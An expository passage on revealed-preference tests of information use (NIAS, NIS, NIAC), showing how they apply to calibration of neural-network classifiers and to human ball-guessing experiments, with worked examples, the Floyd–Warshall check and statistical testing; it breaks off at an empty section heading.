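In *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, also from 2016, Bergemann and Morris consider a depositor who can stay with a bank or withdraw. Half of all banks are solvent. Withdrawing gives a payoff of 0, and staying gives $-1$ if the bank is insolvent and, say, 0.9 if it is solvent. Suppose the depositor makes 1,000 such decisions, 500 of them about solvent banks. Staying with all the solvent banks gains 450, so the depositor can then stay with up to 450 of the 500 insolvent ones without violating obedience. A depositor who stays with 90% of insolvent banks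 may therefore be acting optimally on poor information, such as the results of a stress test designed to let most weak banks through.

The limits are tighter if the analyst knows part of what the depositor saw. Suppose the depositor has also read a report that correctly identifies 70% of the solvent banks and 70% of the insolvent ones. Obedience must now hold separately for banks with good reports and banks with bad ones. The banks with bad reports include 150 solvent and 350 insolvent ones. Staying with the 150 solvent banks gains 135, which offsets the loss from staying with at most 135 insolvent ones. Among the banks with good reports, the depositor can stay with all 150 insolvent ones, because the gain from the 350 solvent ones offsets the loss. The depositor can therefore stay with at most 285 insolvent banks in total, or 57% of them.

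### From NIAS to calibration

Caplin and colleagues call their version of NIAS for algorithms *loss calibration*. An algorithm is loss calibrated if replacing every instance of one prediction with another never lowers the loss. They know of no earlier proposal for such a condition in machine learning. But for algorithms that output a score between 0 and 1, the condition is closely related to calibration, which researchers have studied for decades.

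The connection depends on the loss function. A loss function is *proper* if a forecaster can minimise its expected loss by reporting its true probability, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. Squared error is strictly proper. If a detector gives a group of parts the score $r$, and a fraction $p$ of them are faulty, its average squared error is

$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2=(r-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

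Only the first term depends on the score, and it is smallest when $r=p$. If a detector is loss-calibrated, 30% of the parts it scores 0.3 must therefore be faulty, and likewise for every other score, which is ordinary calibration. The same reasoning applies to any strictly proper loss, including cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. The revealed posterior of a score is the frequency of faults among cases with that score, and such a loss makes that frequency the only optimal score. Conversely, if the scores are calibrated, no wholesale switch can lower a proper loss.

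For squared error, the formula also gives the size of a failure. If 75% of parts with a score of 0.9 are faulty, changing the score to 0.75 would reduce the average loss for those parts by $0.15^2$, or 0.0225.

With other loss functions, an uncalibrated score can give the lowest average loss. For absolute error, the average loss is $p(1-r)+(1-p)r$. If 60% of a group of parts are faulty, a score of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.48, but a score of 1 gives a loss of 0.40. A detector that scored these parts at 1 would be loss calibrated but badly overconfident. Giving extra weight to one class in training also distorts the best score, as in Caplin and colleagues' X-ray network.

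Calibrated scores are useful because the factory can set whatever threshold its error costs require, and the resulting flags will satisfy NIAS. The fault rate in each group equals the group's average score, which is at or above the threshold for flagged parts and below it for passed parts.

### Are current classifiers calibrated?

In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks were systematically overconfident. A network might be 90% confident in answers that were right only 80% of the time. According to Caplin and colleagues, the problem was worse in larger networks, and averaging several networks' outputs reduced it. Overconfident networks fail NIAS under a strictly proper loss. In 2021, Matthias Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers and found that the most accurate ones were by then well calibrated.

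More recent work finds errors in the other direction. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six types of network on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The three newer types, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their scores implied. The ConvNeXt network was right 86.2% of the time, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 9.4 percentage points. The Vision Transformer, an older network, was right 81.8% of the time, with an average gap of 3.8 points.

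Underconfidence also violates NIAS under a strictly proper loss, because higher scores would reduce the loss, but it may not violate NIAS under the loss used in training. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes *label smoothing*, a common technique that makes the training labels less extreme. With two classes and a typical setting, a label of 1 becomes 0.95 and a label of 0 becomes 0.05. The best score for a group with fault rate $p$ is then $0.9p+0.05$, so a network that could identify a fault with certainty should give it a score of 0.95. This score is too low under ordinary cross-entropy but optimal under the smoothed loss. An analyst who finds underconfidence therefore needs to check how the network was trained before concluding that it failed to minimise its training loss.

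*Temperature scaling*, a popular way to correct scores after training, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This amounts to a wholesale switch, because cases that had the same scores before still do afterwards. In Hekler and colleagues' tests, it reduced the average gap from 9.4 points to 1.6 for ConvNeXt and from 3.8 to 2.1 for the Vision Transformer. Since rescaling adds no information about the photographs, most of ConvNeXt's calibration error must have come from the scale of its scores.

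The right scale depends on the cases, however. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the photographs, accuracy fell by more than confidence did, which brought the newer networks closer to calibration without any correction. With the most severe corruption, temperature scaling fitted to the original photographs left EVA's gap 3.4 points larger than it was without correction.

Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks, with images ranging from satellite pictures to mammograms. Classifiers built on *foundation models*, large networks already trained on broad collections of data, were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. Combining several networks improved calibration further. But methods that improved calibration on unfamiliar kinds of image often made it worse on familiar ones. Medical images also gave different results from ordinary photographs.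 On all four of Hekler and colleagues' biomedical datasets, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whether the designs were old or new. So neither the old generalisation that neural networks are overconfident nor its opposite is a good guide to any particular classifier.

Most of this research treats one label per case as the truth. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) notes that the standard correction methods share this assumption. Suppose three out of five inspectors call each of 100 parts faulty. A majority vote would label all 100 as faulty, so a score of 0.6 would look much too low, even though it equals the share of inspectors who call each part faulty. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) instead measures calibration on datasets that record how people's labels vary. Before applying NIAS in such cases, the analyst must decide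 whether the state is "the part is faulty" or "an inspector would call it faulty", because the result of the test can depend on that choice.

### Failures hidden by pooling

A system can satisfy NIAS overall and still fail for a recognisable group of cases. Suppose a detector flags 100 parts from two suppliers, and the two kinds of error cost the same:

| Flagged parts | Faulty | Sound | Loss from flagging | Loss from passing |
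|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 50 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Supplier B | 10 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Both | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

Taken together, the flags satisfy the test, because 60 of the 100 flagged parts are faulty. But only 10 of the 40 flagged parts from supplier B are faulty, so passing those 40 would reduce the loss by 20. The flags could therefore be optimal given some information, but not given any information that includes the supplier's identity. The depositor example used the same reasoning, where the analyst had to apply obedience separately to banks with good and bad reports.

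The failure shows that the supplier's identity carries useful information that the detector didn't use, but it doesn't show why. If the supplier couldn't be determined from the detector's inputs, the detector may have made the best use of the information it had, and the factory could improve it by adding the supplier to those inputs. If each part is stamped with the supplier's name and the stamp is visible in the scan, the inputs did contain the information. Even then, the detector may never have learned to read the stamp, or it may have distinguished the suppliers internally and still flagged their parts in the same way. The same table could result from any of these cases.

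Using a separate table for each group can only make the test stricter, because adding up the inequalities shows that choices satisfying NIAS in every group also satisfy it overall. The analyst should define the groups using only characteristics that the system could in principle have known before it acted. Otherwise, the system could fail merely because it lacked information it could not have had. For example, if the analyst split the parts by whether they were faulty, every false alarm would count as a violation.

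The same problem affects scores. Suppose an algorithm predicts a 60% chance that a share price will rise, and does so equally often after good and bad news. If the price then rises 50% of the time after good news and 70% of the time after bad news, the predictions are calibrated overall but too optimistic after good news and too pessimistic after bad. Caplin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Frank, Gao and Yang that used a test of this kind and found that algorithms' predictions of stock prices overreact to news.

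Pooling can also hide differences between decision makers. The figures from the ball-guessing experiment combine all participants, so some may have been wrong more often than right even though the group satisfied NIAS.

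## Testing whether the information was well chosen

A detector with no sensors can satisfy NIAS, but the factory's managers still want to know whether it could have learned more. They can't tell from a single table of flags and faults, because it doesn't show what other information was available or what it would have cost.

The observer therefore needs evidence of what else the system could have learned, and changing the payoffs can provide it. If the factory increases the loss from missed faults and the detector starts to distinguish parts it used to treat alike, that distinction must have been feasible before. The observer can then ask whether it was already worth making under the old losses. New losses change what is worth learning without changing what the system can learn. Everything else has to stay the same, because a better sensor or a different mix of parts would change what the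 system can learn. Caplin and Dean also let the set of available actions change, since a new action can make information more valuable.

An engineer changes the payoffs for a machine-learning system by retraining it on the same data with a different loss function. The tests then apply to the training procedure, because training determines what the network learns to distinguish, and this is fixed once training ends.

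### The value matrix

Suppose an engineer trains the factory's detector twice. A false alarm costs 1 both times, but a missed fault costs 5 under loss 1 and only 1 under loss 2. On the same 1,000 parts, the two versions produce these counts:

| | Flagged, faulty | Flagged, sound | Passed, faulty | Passed, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 60 | 90 | 40 | 810 |
| Version 2 | 30 | 10 | 70 | 890 |

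Each version satisfies NIAS under its own loss function. Version 1 loses 290 under loss 1, and version 2 loses 80 under loss 2.

Version 1's information would have been worse for loss 2. Version 1 makes the same choices as the detector in the previous sections, and with both errors penalised equally, the best use of version 1's information is to pass every part. That loses 100, which is worse than 80.

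Caplin and colleagues arrange such figures in a *value matrix*. The entry in row $m$ and column $n$ is the lowest loss under loss function $m$ that the information revealed under loss function $n$ allows:

$$G(m,n)=\sum_{a}\min_{b}\sum_{\omega}P_n(a,\omega)\,L_m(b,\omega).$$

Here $P_n$ is the table of joint frequencies from the version trained on loss $n$, and $L_m(b,\omega)$ is the loss from action $b$ in state $\omega$. The formula takes each action in the table, replaces it everywhere with whichever action is best under loss $m$, and adds up the losses. A second matrix compares each entry with the diagonal entry in its row:

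$$D(m,n)=G(m,n)-G(m,m).$$

If NIAS holds, $G(m,m)$ is the loss the system actually incurred, so $D(m,n)$ is the change in loss from borrowing the other information. For the two detectors, counting losses per 1,000 parts,

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}290&360\\100&80\end{pmatrix},\qquad D=\begin{pmatrix}0&70\\20&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

### Fixed capacity

*No Improving Switches*, or NIS, requires that borrowed information never reduce the loss. Together with NIAS, this means

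$$D(m,n)\ge 0\quad\text{for all } m \text{ and } n.$$

Caplin and colleagues call the condition on $D$ *strong loss adaptedness* and state NIAS separately. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* combines the two in one inequality, which compares the utility the system obtained with the most it could have obtained from each table. The inequality reduces to NIAS when the table is the system's own. The two detectors satisfy NIS because each does better under its own loss function than it could with the other's information.

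The reason for the condition is that, with a fixed feasible set, any information the system used under one loss function was also available under the others. But the observer sees only the information revealed by the actions. The system may have known more, and the proof has to account for this possibility.

An information structure is a *garbling* of another if one can produce its signals by relabelling the other's signals, possibly at random, without looking at the state again. If $\pi$ is the original structure and $\pi'$ the garbling, then

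$$\pi'(t\mid\omega)=\sum_s b(t\mid s)\,\pi(s\mid\omega),$$

where $b(t\mid s)$ is the probability of relabelling signal $s$ as $t$. These probabilities add up to 1 for each $s$ and do not depend on the state. The proof needs only the easy half of Blackwell's theorem, which is that a garbling never allows a lower loss than the original, whatever the loss function. Anyone with the original signals could relabel them and then copy the best policy for the garbled ones.

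Caplin and Dean prove that the revealed information is always a garbling of the true information, because the system does the relabelling when it turns signals into actions. Suppose the 150 parts that version 1 flagged were of two kinds. Fifty returned a loud echo, and 40 of those were faulty. The other 100 returned a faint echo, and 20 of those were faulty. Under loss 1, flagging both kinds is right, so the table doesn't show the difference between them. Under loss 2, someone who heard the echoes would flag only the loud ones and lose 30 on these 150 parts, whereas the observer calculates a loss of 60.

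Now let $V(m,n)$ be the lowest loss under loss function $m$ with the information the system *truly* had under loss function $n$. If the system chose the best feasible information each time, then

$$G(m,m)=V(m,m)\le V(m,n)\le G(m,n).$$

The equality holds because the system acted optimally under its own loss function, so both terms equal its actual loss. The first inequality holds because the information used under $n$ was also feasible under $m$, and the second follows from Blackwell's theorem. NIS is therefore necessary for capacity-constrained learning.

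It is also sufficient. Suppose the data satisfy NIS and the only feasible structures are the ones the data reveal. Then the structure revealed under each loss function is at least as good for that function as any other in the set, and NIAS ensures that the observed actions are optimal given that structure. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* proves the theorem this way.

The data can satisfy NIS even if the system did not use the best information available, as the hidden echoes illustrate. If version 1 really detected them, its information would have allowed a loss of 70 under loss 2, because passing the other 850 parts loses 40. Version 2 lost 80, so in that case the training procedure failed to use the best information it could get. The data still satisfy NIS because they also fit a detector that received the same echo from all 150 parts.

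A system that never chooses its information can also pass. In *signal detection theory*, from psychology, a person's perception stays the same while their rule for responding changes with the rewards. A detector with one fixed scan and an adjustable threshold works the same way. If it sets the threshold correctly for each loss function, it satisfies NIS, because its feasible set contains only one structure.

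NIS is much more demanding when the payoffs change only in size. Suppose two states are equally likely, and a correct guess of either earns the same reward. If the data satisfy NIAS, the expected payoff is the reward times the share of correct guesses. NIS then requires accuracy to be the same at every reward, because otherwise the more accurate information would have earned more at the rewards where accuracy was lower. In Dean and Neligh's ball-guessing experiment, accuracy rose with the reward, so the pooled data violate NIS.

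### Costly learning

If information is costly, one would expect greater accuracy at higher rewards. The observer doesn't know the cost function, but it must be the same under every loss function.

Write $K(n)$ for the cost of the information the system truly had under loss function $n$. If the system minimised the sum of its loss and the cost, then

$$G(m,m)+K(m)\;\le\; V(m,n)+K(n)\;\le\; G(m,n)+K(n).$$

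The second inequality is again Blackwell's theorem. Rearranging gives

$$K(m)-K(n)\le D(m,n).$$

Now take any cycle of loss functions, say from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and back to 1, and add up these inequalities. On the left, every cost appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$[K(1)-K(2)]+[K(2)-K(3)]+[K(3)-K(1)]=0.$$

So the sum on the right cannot be negative, whatever the costs are. This is *No Improving Attention Cycles*, or NIAC:

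$$D(m_1,m_2)+D(m_2,m_3)+\dots+D(m_J,m_1)\ge 0$$

for every cycle. In words, if each decision problem took over the information used in the next one around the cycle, the total loss would not fall. Caplin and colleagues call an algorithm that meets this condition *loss adapted*.

NIS implies NIAC, because a sum of non-negative numbers is non-negative. The guessing task shows how much weaker NIAC is. With rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ and shares of correct guesses $c_1$ and $c_2$, the two-problem version of NIAC becomes

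$$(r_2-r_1)(c_2-c_1)\ge 0 .$$

Accuracy may rise with the reward or stay the same, but it may not fall.

In Caplin and Dean's example of a failure, two states are equally likely. In problem A, one action pays 10 in state 1 and the other pays 20 in state 2. In problem B, the second action pays only 10. Either action pays nothing in the wrong state. The decision maker picks the matching action two-thirds of the time in problem A and three-quarters of the time in problem B. The choices in each problem satisfy NIAS, but only just in problem A, because both actions have an expected payoff of 6⅔ when the decision maker takes the first one.

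This time the entries are payoffs, so higher is better:

| | Information used in A | Information used in B |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff in problem A | 10 | 11¼ |
| Payoff in problem B | 6⅔ | 7½ |

The observed assignment of information to problems yields a total payoff of 10 + 7½ = 17½. Swapping the information would yield 11¼ + 6⅔ = 17 11/12, so no cost function can explain the observed choices. The decision maker did not use the more accurate information in problem A, where it would have raised the payoff by 1¼, so it must cost at least 1¼ more than the less accurate information. But the decision maker did use it in problem B, where it raised the payoff by only 5/6, so it must cost at most 5/6 more.

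A small matrix from Caplin and colleagues has the same problem, now with losses:

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad D=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Under loss 1 the system lost 1, but it could have lost nothing with the information it used under loss 2, so NIS fails. Information costs could explain this choice only if the information used under loss 2 cost at least 1 more than the information used under loss 1. But under loss 2, the system used that information to reduce its loss by only 0.5. The sum around the cycle is −0.5, so NIAC fails too.

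Suppose we change the lower-left entry of $G$ from 1 to 2. The better information now saves 1.5 under loss 2, and the sum around the cycle becomes 0.5. Any extra cost between 1 and 1.5 explains both choices, so the data fit costly learning. They still don't fit a fixed capacity, because the top row is unchanged and the system could still have lost nothing under loss 1.

### Finding costs that fit

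NIAC is also sufficient for costly learning, provided NIAS holds. The proof requires costs that satisfy every inequality $K(m)-K(n)\le D(m,n)$ at once, and the lengths of shortest paths do.

Draw a point for each loss function, and an arrow from each point $m$ to each other point $n$ with length $D(m,n)$. Some lengths may be negative, but NIAC ensures that no closed loop has a negative total. Going around a loop therefore never shortens a journey, and every pair of points has a shortest path between them. Choose one point as the destination, and let $K(m)$ be the length of the shortest path from $m$ to it. One way to get there from $m$ is to go to $n$ first and then follow the shortest path from $n$. The shortest path from $m$ can't be longer than that, so

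$$K(m)\le D(m,n)+K(n),$$

which is the inequality we need. If some of these costs are negative, adding the same constant to all of them changes none of the comparisons. Finally, give every structure that the data do not reveal an infinite cost. Each revealed structure is then the best choice under its own loss function, and NIAS again ensures that the actions are optimal. If two loss functions reveal the same structure, the value of $D$ between them is zero in both directions, so the structure gets the same cost both times.

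Caplin and Dean originally found the costs in a different way. They treated the decision problems as buyers and the revealed structures as goods, with one good for each buyer. Any reassignment of the goods breaks up into separate cycles, so under NIAC no reassignment raises the total payoff. A 1957 theorem by Tjalling Koopmans and Martin Beckmann then guarantees that there are prices at which no buyer would gain by switching to another good, and these prices are the costs.

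Caplin and Dean prove that adding three assumptions about costs rules out no further data. The assumptions are that a garbling never costs more than the original, that choosing between two structures at random costs no more than their average, and that learning nothing is free. They may seem more natural than giving everything unobserved an infinite cost. In part of the construction, they give each garbling the cost of the least costly revealed structure that could produce it. The system then never has a reason to switch from that structure to the garbling, which costs the same and is no more useful.

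Data can satisfy NIAS and NIAC and still violate the assumption that more information always costs strictly more. Suppose that under some loss function the system used a more informative structure when a garbling of it, revealed elsewhere in the data, would have done equally well. Then $D$ is zero, and the more informative structure can't cost more than the garbling.

### Checking many loss functions

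With two loss functions there is only one cycle to check. With three, as in Caplin and colleagues' X-ray experiment, there are five, and with ten there are more than a million. Checking only pairs is not enough, as this example with three loss functions shows:

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}10&8&12\\14&10&8\\13&14&10\end{pmatrix},\qquad D=\begin{pmatrix}0&-2&2\\4&0&-2\\3&4&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Swapping information between two problems raises the total loss by 2 for two of the pairs and by 5 for the third. But if problem 1 gets the information from problem 2, problem 2 gets it from problem 3, and problem 3 gets it from problem 1, the total loss changes by −2 − 2 + 3 = −1.

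*Rationalizable learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2025) avoids listing the cycles by using the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. The algorithm starts with a copy $W$ of the matrix $D$. For each loss function $k$ in turn, it replaces every entry $W(m,n)$ with $W(m,k)+W(k,n)$ if that sum is smaller. With $M$ loss functions this takes about $M^3$ comparisons, or 1,000 for ten. The data satisfy NIAC exactly when the diagonal of the final matrix contains only zeros. A negative number on the diagonal means that some cycle back to the starting point reduces the total loss.

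In the example, the direct path from problem 3 to problem 2 has length 4. Allowing paths through problem 1 shortens it to 3 − 2 = 1. Allowing paths through problem 2 then produces a loop from problem 3 to problem 2 and back, with length 1 − 2 = −1. This makes the third diagonal entry negative, so the data fail the test.

If the lower-left entry of $G$ were 15 instead of 13, taking the information from problem 1 would raise the loss in problem 3 by 5, and the data would pass. The algorithm would end with

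$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&-2&-4\\3&0&-2\\5&3&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last column gives the lengths of the shortest paths to problem 3, which are −4, −2 and 0. Adding 4 to each gives costs of 0, 2 and 4 for the three information structures. We can check these costs against the value matrix. With the loss included, the three structures' total costs are 10, 10 and 16 under loss 1; 14, 12 and 12 under loss 2; and 15, 16 and 14 under loss 3. In each case, the structure the system used has the lowest total or ties for it.

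The method resembles the search for loops in a shopper's purchases. Caplin and colleagues compare NIS with Samuelson's original axiom, which applies to two purchases at a time, and NIAC with the *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, which also rules out longer loops. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) proves that NIAC is a special case of the generalized axiom.

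NIAC puts almost no restriction on the form of the cost, so data that pass it can still violate a theory that assumes a more specific cost. NIAC rules out any gain from moving whole information structures between problems. Some theories assume that the cost is a sum over the separate posteriors, as it is when the cost is the expected fall in entropy. Under this assumption, single posteriors can also be moved between problems, and Tommaso Denti's 2022 condition, *No Improving Posterior Cycles*, rules out any gain from moving them. *Posterior-Mean Separable Costs of Information Acquisition* (2023) strengthens the condition further for costs that depend only on the average state each posterior implies. A system that passes NIAC but fails one of these stricter tests may still be balancing losses against another kind of cost.

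### Information gathered in stages

So far the system has chosen all its information at once. Many systems collect some information, decide whether it is enough, and collect more if it isn't. A detector might scan every part once and repeat the scan only for the parts that return a strong echo. Abraham Wald studied this kind of sequential sampling in the 1940s, and it is also the natural way to describe a search.

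Caplin and Dean extend their theorem to a decision maker who, in each of a limited number of periods, either stops and acts or acquires another signal. The choice of signal and its cost may depend on everything learned so far. The observer sees only the final action and the true state, not the number of signals or how long the decision took. NIAS and NIAC are still necessary and sufficient.

This is because the payoff depends only on what the decision maker believes when it stops. Any plan for gathering signals produces a distribution of final posteriors, and hence an information structure, at an expected cost. Suppose the first scan costs 0.01 per part, the second costs 0.10, and 17% of parts need both. The plan is equivalent to a single structure with an expected cost of 0.027 per part. If several plans lead to the same structure, the decision maker uses the cheapest. Choosing a plan therefore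 amounts to choosing a structure and paying its cost, which is the problem that NIAS and NIAC already describe.

The argument requires the cost of gathering information to be separate from the payoff. If waiting reduced the payoff by a fixed percentage, as discounting does, the loss would be larger when the stakes were higher. The same plan would then have a different cost in each decision problem, and the costs would no longer cancel around a cycle.

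## Judging a pass or a failure with finite data

NIAS, NIS and NIAC are conditions on exact probabilities, but a tester has only frequencies from a sample. In the factory, version 2 of the detector lost 80 per 1,000 parts under loss 2, and would have lost 100 with version 1's information. The difference of 20 comes entirely from the 40 parts that version 2 flagged, of which 30 were faulty and 10 were sound. The *standard error* of the difference, which measures how much it typically varies between samples of this size, is about $\sqrt{40}$, or 6.3. A true difference of zero would rarely produce a sample difference of 20, so the engineer can be fairly confident that this NIS inequality holds. With only 100 parts in the same proportions, the difference and its standard error would both be 2, so chance could easily explain why the inequality held in the sample.

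The calculation assumes that both versions scan the same parts. With separate batches, one might happen to contain more faulty parts than the other, and the standard error for 1,000 parts would double to about 13.

### Not rejected and supported

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that the condition holds. The *p-value* is the probability that chance would then produce a violation at least as large as the one in the sample, and the tester rejects the condition if this is below some level, often 5%. A small sample seldom leads to rejection, even when the condition fails. To conclude that the data *support* the condition, the tester has to assume instead that it fails or only just holds, and reject that assumption. The data from the 1,000 parts support the inequality, while the data from the 100 parts neither support nor reject it.

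An experiment in the 2014 working paper by Caplin and Dean shows how much the two standards can differ. On each screen, 24 subjects saw 29, 31, 69 or 71 red balls among 100. In some problems, telling 29 from 31 paid ten times as much as in others, and likewise for 69 and 71. NIAC then implies six inequalities between pairs of problems, roughly meaning that subjects should be right more often where it pays more. All six held in the pooled data, so there were no grounds for rejection, but only three of the differences were significant at the 5% level. When the stakes rose for telling 29 from 31, accuracy went from 64% to 75% (p = 0.02). For 69 and 71, it went from 66% to 69% (p = 0.33).

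If no simple formula gives the standard error, the tester can use the *bootstrap*, as Caplin, Martin and Marx do for their X-ray network. A computer draws cases at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it has a new sample the same size as the test set. It rebuilds the tables and recalculates the inequalities, then repeats the procedure many times. The spread of the results approximates how much they would vary between real samples.

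Whether a subject passes a bootstrap test depends on how many bootstrap samples are allowed to violate the condition. Dewan and Neligh (2019), in *Estimating Information Cost Functions in Models of Rational Inattention*, used the bootstrap to test NIAS for individual subjects. According to *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, a subject passed if no more than 5% of the bootstrap samples violated NIAS for any action. This is closer to requiring evidence that the subject satisfies NIAS than to an ordinary test, which would fail a subject only if nearly all the samples violated it.

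Counting violations can be useless for testing NIS, which requires equal accuracy at every reward in a guessing task. Two sample accuracies are almost never exactly equal, so nearly every sample violates NIS even if the decision maker's capacity is fixed. The tester has to check whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. No finite sample can establish exact equality, though a large one can show that any difference is small.

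### One comparison or all of them

For example, in an experiment from Dean and Neligh's *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (2023), 52 participants guessed whether there were 49 or 51 red balls, making 50 guesses at each of four reward levels. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and each point gave a 1% chance of winning $40. Because points are chances of winning a fixed prize, expected utility is proportional to points, however much a participant values $40.

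At 5 points, participants were right in 67% of rounds, so they earned 0.67 × 5 = 3.35 points on average. At 40 points, they identified 49 correctly in 38% of rounds and 51 correctly in 33%, so they were right in 71%. With that information, they would have earned 0.71 × 5 = 3.55 points at the lower reward, 0.20 more than they did, so the sample violates NIS. Swapping the information between the two problems would have lowered earnings at the higher reward from 28.4 to 26.8, for a total loss of 1.4 points across both problems, so NIAC holds.

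The p-value for this violation is 0.03. But the four rewards allow six comparisons between a lower reward and a higher one, and a tester who makes six independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. The *Bonferroni correction* limits that chance to 5% by dividing the level by the number of comparisons. The level becomes 0.0083, so 0.03 is no longer significant. The correction can miss real violations, though, because it ignores the pattern across comparisons. In this experiment, all six comparisons violate NIS in the sample, with p-values from below 0.01 to 0.33, and none of the six comparisons in the opposite direction does.

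A joint test uses all the comparisons at once. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* uses the Wald test, which measures how far the estimated frequencies are from the nearest ones that satisfy the condition, taking sampling error into account. The test gives a p-value below 0.01 for the accuracies at all four rewards together, so the data reject fixed capacity. For NIAC with many loss functions, a joint test is the only practical choice, because a Bonferroni correction for every cycle would leave almost no chance of detecting a violation.

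### The size of a violation

With enough data, even a trivial violation becomes significant, so the tester also needs to know how much utility it costs. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* proposes an *Improvability Difference Index*. For every pair of problems $m$ and $n$, the tester calculates

$$\frac{(\text{payoff in } m \text{ with the information from } n)-(\text{payoff obtained in } m)}{\text{highest possible payoff in } m}$$

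and takes the largest value, or zero if none is positive. In a guessing task that satisfies NIAS, the index is simply the gap between the highest and the lowest accuracy. For the ball-guessing experiment, the largest gap is between 5 and 95 points. Participants earned 3.34 points at the lowest reward (before rounding) and could have earned 3.77, which is a difference of 8.6% of the maximum of 5. (A summary table in the paper lists 0.17, but its formula gives 8.6%.) A second index is the ratio of the two payoffs, here 0.89.

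The re-analysis covers five perceptual tasks:

| Task | Largest gain, as a share of the maximum | Joint p-value for NIS |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the number of red balls | 8.6% | below 0.01 |
| Judging how many equations are correct | 1.6% | 0.38 |
| Judging which shape is more common | 7% | below 0.01 |
| Counting dots | 24% | below 0.01 |
| Judging an angle | 2% | 0.54 |

The last two tasks come from Dewan and Neligh, whose 81 subjects did both. In one task they had to say whether a screen showed 38, 39, 40, 41 or 42 dots, and in the other whether an angle was 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55 degrees. Rewards ranged from 1 to 100 points, and the re-analysis groups them into four levels. Accuracy in counting dots rose from about 48% at the lowest level to about 71% at the highest, while accuracy in judging angles stayed between 44% and 46%.

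A gap of two percentage points is about what chance would produce if the rewards had no effect on angle judgements. Each reward level has roughly 2,000 answers, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 points, and the highest and lowest of four such estimates typically differ by a little over 2 points. The data can't rule out a small change in accuracy, but an increase like the one for dots would have been obvious. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* suggests that effort does little to improve one's judgement of an angle, whereas anyone can count dots more carefully. It also allows that more effort might have helped, but that the rewards were too small to justify it.

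The data from the equations task also fail to reject NIS, but they are weaker evidence about capacity. Participants were already right 83% of the time at 5 points, which left little room for improvement, and there was only one higher reward to compare.

### Could the choices have failed?

In the first experiment in the 2014 paper, 46 subjects did the same ball-guessing task for rewards of $2, $10, $20 and $30. Accuracy rose from 62% at the lowest reward to 77% at the highest. At the 10% level, only one subject significantly violated NIAS, and 83% showed no significant violation of NIAC. Dean, in his list of publications, attributes the experimental results to an earlier version of the 2015 article. Dean and Neligh later took over these experiments and reported in a 2017 working paper that 81% of the subjects in the ball-guessing task showed no significant violation of either condition.

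These percentages are weaker support than they sound because the test is lenient. Someone who tossed a coin in every round would be right half the time at every reward, and so would satisfy both conditions. The test can also miss real violations. If a subject's true accuracy fell from 70% to 60% when the reward rose, 50 rounds at each reward would be enough to detect the drop at the 10% level only about four times in ten. Dean and Neligh call the setting "admittedly undemanding". The better evidence that subjects responded to rewards is that pooled accuracy rose, which was significant at the 0.1% level, and that 54% of subjects changed their choices significantly between rewards.

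One way to judge how demanding a test is would be to calculate how often random behaviour passes it. Barring ties, only one assignment of information to problems satisfies NIAC, so a random assignment would pass with probability 1/2 for two problems, 1/6 for three and 1/24 for four. An algorithm that passes with two loss functions has therefore passed a very weak test.

Caplin and Dean compared their subjects with simulated ones. For each problem and state, the simulation drew a random number for each action and scaled the numbers to add up to 1, which gave the choice probabilities. The real subjects' losses from violations were distributed differently from the simulated subjects' losses (p < 0.0001). But the simulated subjects are a weak benchmark, because their accuracy varies erratically between problems. The coin-tosser also chooses at random, yet has no true losses. The comparison therefore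 rules out erratic behaviour, but not indifference to the rewards.

Small losses mean little without a benchmark such as random choice. Dean and Daniel Martin measured violations of ordinary revealed preference in household purchases. Dean reports that the violations were small in absolute terms, but that the households were only moderately more rational than random choice.

A better-designed experiment can make a particular rival theory fail. In another of Caplin and Dean's experiments, subjects chose between a safe option that paid 23 in both states and a second option that paid 21 in the first state and 25 in the second. They had little reason to examine the screen, and in the second state they chose the second option only 23% of the time. Caplin and Dean then added a third option that paid 40 in the first state and nothing in the second. This made it worth finding out the state, and subjects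 now chose the second option 39% of the time in the second state. If their information had been fixed, adding an option could not have made them choose an existing one more often.

More specific theories are also easier to refute. If the cost of information is proportional to the expected fall in entropy, the logarithm of the odds of a correct guess must be proportional to the reward. In Dean and Neligh's pooled data, the odds were about two to one at 5 points. At 95 points, 19 times the reward, they should have been $2^{19}$ to one, or more than 500,000 to one. The observed rise to three to one satisfies NIAC but is far smaller than the entropy model predicts. Pooling subjects with different information costs could produce such a discrepancy, but Dean and Neligh also found that individual subjects typically responded less strongly than the model predicts.

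Richer data can also reveal failures that accuracy figures alone could not show. In *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023) asked participants how much they would pay to make a task easier. Their willingness to pay rose with the reward for accuracy, but by less than it would have if they had correctly understood their own costs of attention.

### Pooling subjects or training runs

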